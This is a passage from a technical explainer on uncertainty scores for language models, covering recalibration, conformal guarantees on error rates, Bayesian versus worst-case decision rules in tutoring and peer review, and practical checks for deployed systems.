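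The third part has a larger problem, which is that a score of 0 is much less reliable for medicine than for history. Of its 250 questions with that score, 200 are about history and 50 are about medicine. The system gets 8 of the history questions wrong (4%) and 14 of the medical ones (28%). It should probably pass all the medical questions on, but with only 50 of them the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so it would be wise to label more first. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) supports correcting scores by group. Its method adjusts scores within topics and within groups based on features of the model's written reasoning. Adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier loss on new questions for all four datasets.

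Recalibrating the confidence that models state can greatly reduce calibration error. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) did this with isotonic regression. For one model, the error fell on six of seven datasets, from 0.32 to 0.04 on one but only from 0.29 to 0.16 on another. It rose slightly on the seventh, where it was already below 0.02.

However, a correction that always rises with the score does not change the order of the questions, as *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) notes. The same procedure can convert entropy, or any other score, into an expected loss, so a score already in task units is most useful when there are too few labelled questions to fit the correction. This is most likely when the loss has no upper limit, because a single answer that is off by 50 years raises the average of a 50-question bin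 by a year.

### Guarantees on the average error

A corrected score is still an estimate. Conformal methods use labelled questions to choose a threshold that keeps the average error below a limit α, even if the score is badly calibrated.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, applied such a method to models that translate questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. For each question, they sampled 50 queries, grouped those that returned the same result, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. This is 1 minus the minimum right-or-wrong risk. The system answers if the share is at least λ. Its loss is 1 if it answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. If R̂(λ) is the average loss on n labelled questions, the method picks the smallest λ for which

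n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Half of the 508 questions (254) served as labelled questions. With α = 0.10, the system may give at most 24 wrong answers on these, since (24 + 1)/255 is 0.098 and (25 + 1)/255 is 0.102. The added 1 covers the new question, on the pessimistic assumption that the system will get it wrong.

This works because, if the 254 questions and the new one are shuffled together, each of the 255 is equally likely to be the new one. If a threshold allows at most 25 wrong answers among them, the chance that the new question is one of those answered wrongly is at most 25/255. Raising the threshold never adds a wrong answer, so setting it as if the new question would be answered wrongly can only lower the risk.

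The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the questions is equally probable. A random split of one collection satisfies this, but questions from new users, on new topics or for a new version of the model usually don't. Liu and colleagues calibrated on questions about 9 databases, tested on questions about 10 others, and presented the result as a stress test that the guarantee doesn't cover. Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate was above the target, and the system missed the target in 14 of them.

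Even with exchangeable questions, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose nine in ten questions are about famous bridges, which the model always dates correctly, and the rest are about obscure ones, which it always gets wrong with full confidence. A 10% limit on errors is met, even though everyone who asks about an obscure bridge gets a wrong answer.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* that a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of question groups shifted. Separate thresholds for each group eliminated the observed violations for two of three models on a science exam, but reduced the share of questions answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. Each group also needs enough labels, because even with no errors in 22 answers, the 90% upper bound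 on the error rate is only just below 10%. A guarantee for a group still applies only to the average within that group.

Some methods try to adjust the uncertainty score so that the system abstains more readily. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in nine of ten samples. The entropy-based score is 0.55, just below the abstention threshold of 0.58. The paper's method raises the score to 0.62 because the Sydney answers form a loose cluster, so the system abstains. It would also abstain if the majority answer were correct but its cluster were equally loose, so the method helps only if wrong majority answers tend to form looser clusters than correct ones.

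The limit in the SQL experiment covers all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers only half of them, a 10% limit allows one in five of its answers to be wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) instead aims to control the error rate among the answers given. This is harder because raising the threshold can remove more right answers than wrong ones.

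That stricter target may also require many abstentions. Let μ be the error rate if the system answers everything, and let p be the share of questions it does answer. At most αp of all questions can then have wrong answers, and at best every question it skips would have been an error, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Hence

share of abstentions ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

Kotte calculates that to keep the error rate among answered questions at 10%, a model that gets 24% of all questions wrong must abstain on at least 15.6% of them, and one that gets 42% wrong must abstain on at least 35.6%. An imperfect uncertainty score requires more abstentions than this, so it makes sense to measure the model's overall error rate, μ, before choosing a method.

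The guarantee also depends on the labels. A wrong query counts as correct if it returns the same table as a right one on the benchmark's database. Liu and colleagues asked two SQL experts to judge the answers of two models. Systems calibrated to a 10% error limit with the benchmark's own labels had error rates of 20.0% and 17.2% according to the experts. Stricter automatic labels did not fully solve the problem, since the experts judged about a sixth of the accepted answers wrong and most of the rejected answers not wrong. Having people check a sample of the labels is therefore at least as important as the choice of conformal method.

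### Averaging over possibilities or preparing for the worst

Expected loss weights each possibility by its probability. A more cautious user might prefer the answer that does best in the worst plausible case. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) compares the two approaches on tutoring and peer review, where even experts disagree about what to do.

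In their experiments, the unknown is a category ω, either the right tutoring strategy or the right score for a paper. The sampled responses serve only as candidates. A judge model rates the usefulness u(y, ω) of each response y for each category, and a classifier estimates the probabilities p(ω | x). The Bayesian rule picks the response with the highest expected usefulness:

Σ_ω p(ω | x) · u(y, ω)

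They also used a conformal method to build a set of plausible categories, meant to include the right one at least 95% of the time. A pruned version of the Bayesian rule sums only over this set, so it needs fewer calls to the judge. The risk-averse rule ignores the probabilities and picks the response with the highest minimum rating over the set.

The tutoring experiment used 3,100 test examples from MathDial, a collection of mathematics lessons between human teachers and simulated students. The four strategies were focusing the student on the next step, probing the student's reasoning, telling the solution, and making generic remarks. TutorRL-7B, a model trained for tutoring, generated 32 candidate responses for each example. For peer review, Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion) and Qwen3 (30 billion) each generated 64 reviews per paper. The test papers were 781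 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and 673 papers from NLPEER, a collection of reviewed papers on language technology. Qwen3-14B was the judge, and the chosen responses were graded by separate models trained to assess tutoring or reviews.

The table shows the results, averaged over three runs. Actionability measures how clearly a review tells the researchers what to change.

| Task and measure | One random response | Bayesian | Bayesian, pruned | Risk-averse |
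|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, quality score | 0.858 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.809 |
| Tutoring, rated above the human teacher | 71.6% | 75.4% | 75.2% | 62.2% |
| ICLR actionability, Gemma | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.14 | 2.04 |
| ICLR actionability, Mistral | 1.92 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.13 |
| ICLR actionability, Qwen | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| NLPEER actionability, Gemma | 1.89 | 2.15 | 2.13 | 1.93 |
| NLPEER actionability, Mistral | 1.79 | 2.18 | 2.14 | 1.93 |
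| NLPEER actionability, Qwen | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.35 |

The Bayesian rule beat a random response in every row. The risk-averse rule was worse than a random response for tutoring and for Qwen's NLPEER reviews. It did best on some other criteria. For example, Qwen's ICLR reviews scored 2.96 under the risk-averse rule for how well they supported their claims, compared with 2.88 under the Bayesian rule.

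The risk-averse rule failed at tutoring because the sets of plausible strategies were too large. The classifier predicted the teacher's strategy correctly only 47.3% of the time, and the sets contained on average 77% of the strategies, or about three of the four. More than half of the sets included telling the solution and generic remarks. The judge gives low ratings to responses that suit these strategies because they leave the student little to work out. These strategies were therefore usually the worst case, and the rule chose the responses that fitted them best.

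Suppose a guiding question is rated 3.5 if the right strategy is focusing, 3 if it is probing and 0.5 if it is telling, while a vague remark is rated 1.5 in all three cases. If the strategies have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the guiding question has an expected rating of 2.75, compared with 1.5 for the vague remark. The risk-averse rule compares their worst ratings, 0.5 and 1.5, and picks the vague remark. If the set had left out telling, the worst ratings would have been 3 and 1.5, and the rule would have picked the guiding question.

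When Daheim and Gurevych increased the number of candidate ICLR reviews generated by Mistral from 16 to 192, the Bayesian rule improved on all criteria and the risk-averse rule tended to get worse, which widened the gap between them. A larger pool gives the risk-averse rule more chances to pick a response that suits an unlikely worst case. Someone who fears a particular outcome would do better to assign it a large loss and still weight outcomes by their probabilities, or to let the system abstain.

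Ambiguity also weakens the conformal sets, which assume that each example has one right category. When several reviewers had scored a paper, the researchers could calibrate on all of their scores, but doing so lowers the theoretical guarantee from 95% to 90%. They could not do this for MathDial, which records only one strategy per reply.

It is unclear how much of the Bayesian rule's gain comes from weighing the categories. The baseline was a single random response, while the rule had a judge choose among 32 or 64. The ICLR score classifier was right 32.6% of the time. Replacing it with one that used the human reviews and was right 58.6% of the time hardly changed the quality of the chosen reviews. This suggests that much of the gain comes from having a judge pick the best candidate. A judge that ignored the categories would have been a more informative baseline. The experiment also involved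 no real students, and the models may have seen some of the papers' reviews during training.

### Checks for a system in use

The following checks start with the errors that are easiest to miss.

1. If users find wrong answers that had scores near zero, read a few dozen of them together with their samples. When every sample repeats the error, the question needs an outside source. When the samples disagree but the score is still low, the loss is probably too lenient, as cosine distance was for Darwin and Wallace.

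2. If the system often abstains when its answer would have been right, read the correct answers with the highest scores. The samples may differ only in wording or detail, which calls for a different task form. They may also all be valid, in which case it helps to ask for a complete list.

3. If a few questions account for most of the total risk, recompute the scores from the same samples with another plausible loss. Capping errors at 10 years lowers the first bridge's risk from 5.3 to 1.3 years. With an abstention cost of 3 years, the decision then changes from abstaining to answering, so the user has to decide whether an error of 50 years is really worse than one of 10.

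4. If the system answers a question one day and abstains the next, vary the number of samples and the temperature. Suppose the model disagrees with the displayed answer 30% of the time and abstaining costs 0.35. The system should answer, but it will abstain on 35% of batches of ten samples, 22% of batches of fifty and 12% of batches of a hundred. Extra samples are most useful for questions near the threshold. If nearly every score is zero, the temperature may be too low. Any change to these settings requires a new correction on labelled questions.

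5. If sampling costs a lot and errors remain common, compare the score with one that needs a single response, such as perplexity or the model's stated confidence. Let each method pass on the same number of labelled questions and count the errors it catches. If 20 samples per question catch 60 errors in 1,000 questions and perplexity catches 55, the sampling method uses 20,000 extra responses to catch five more errors, or 4,000 responses for each. That may be worthwhile for drug doses but probably isn't for quiz answers.
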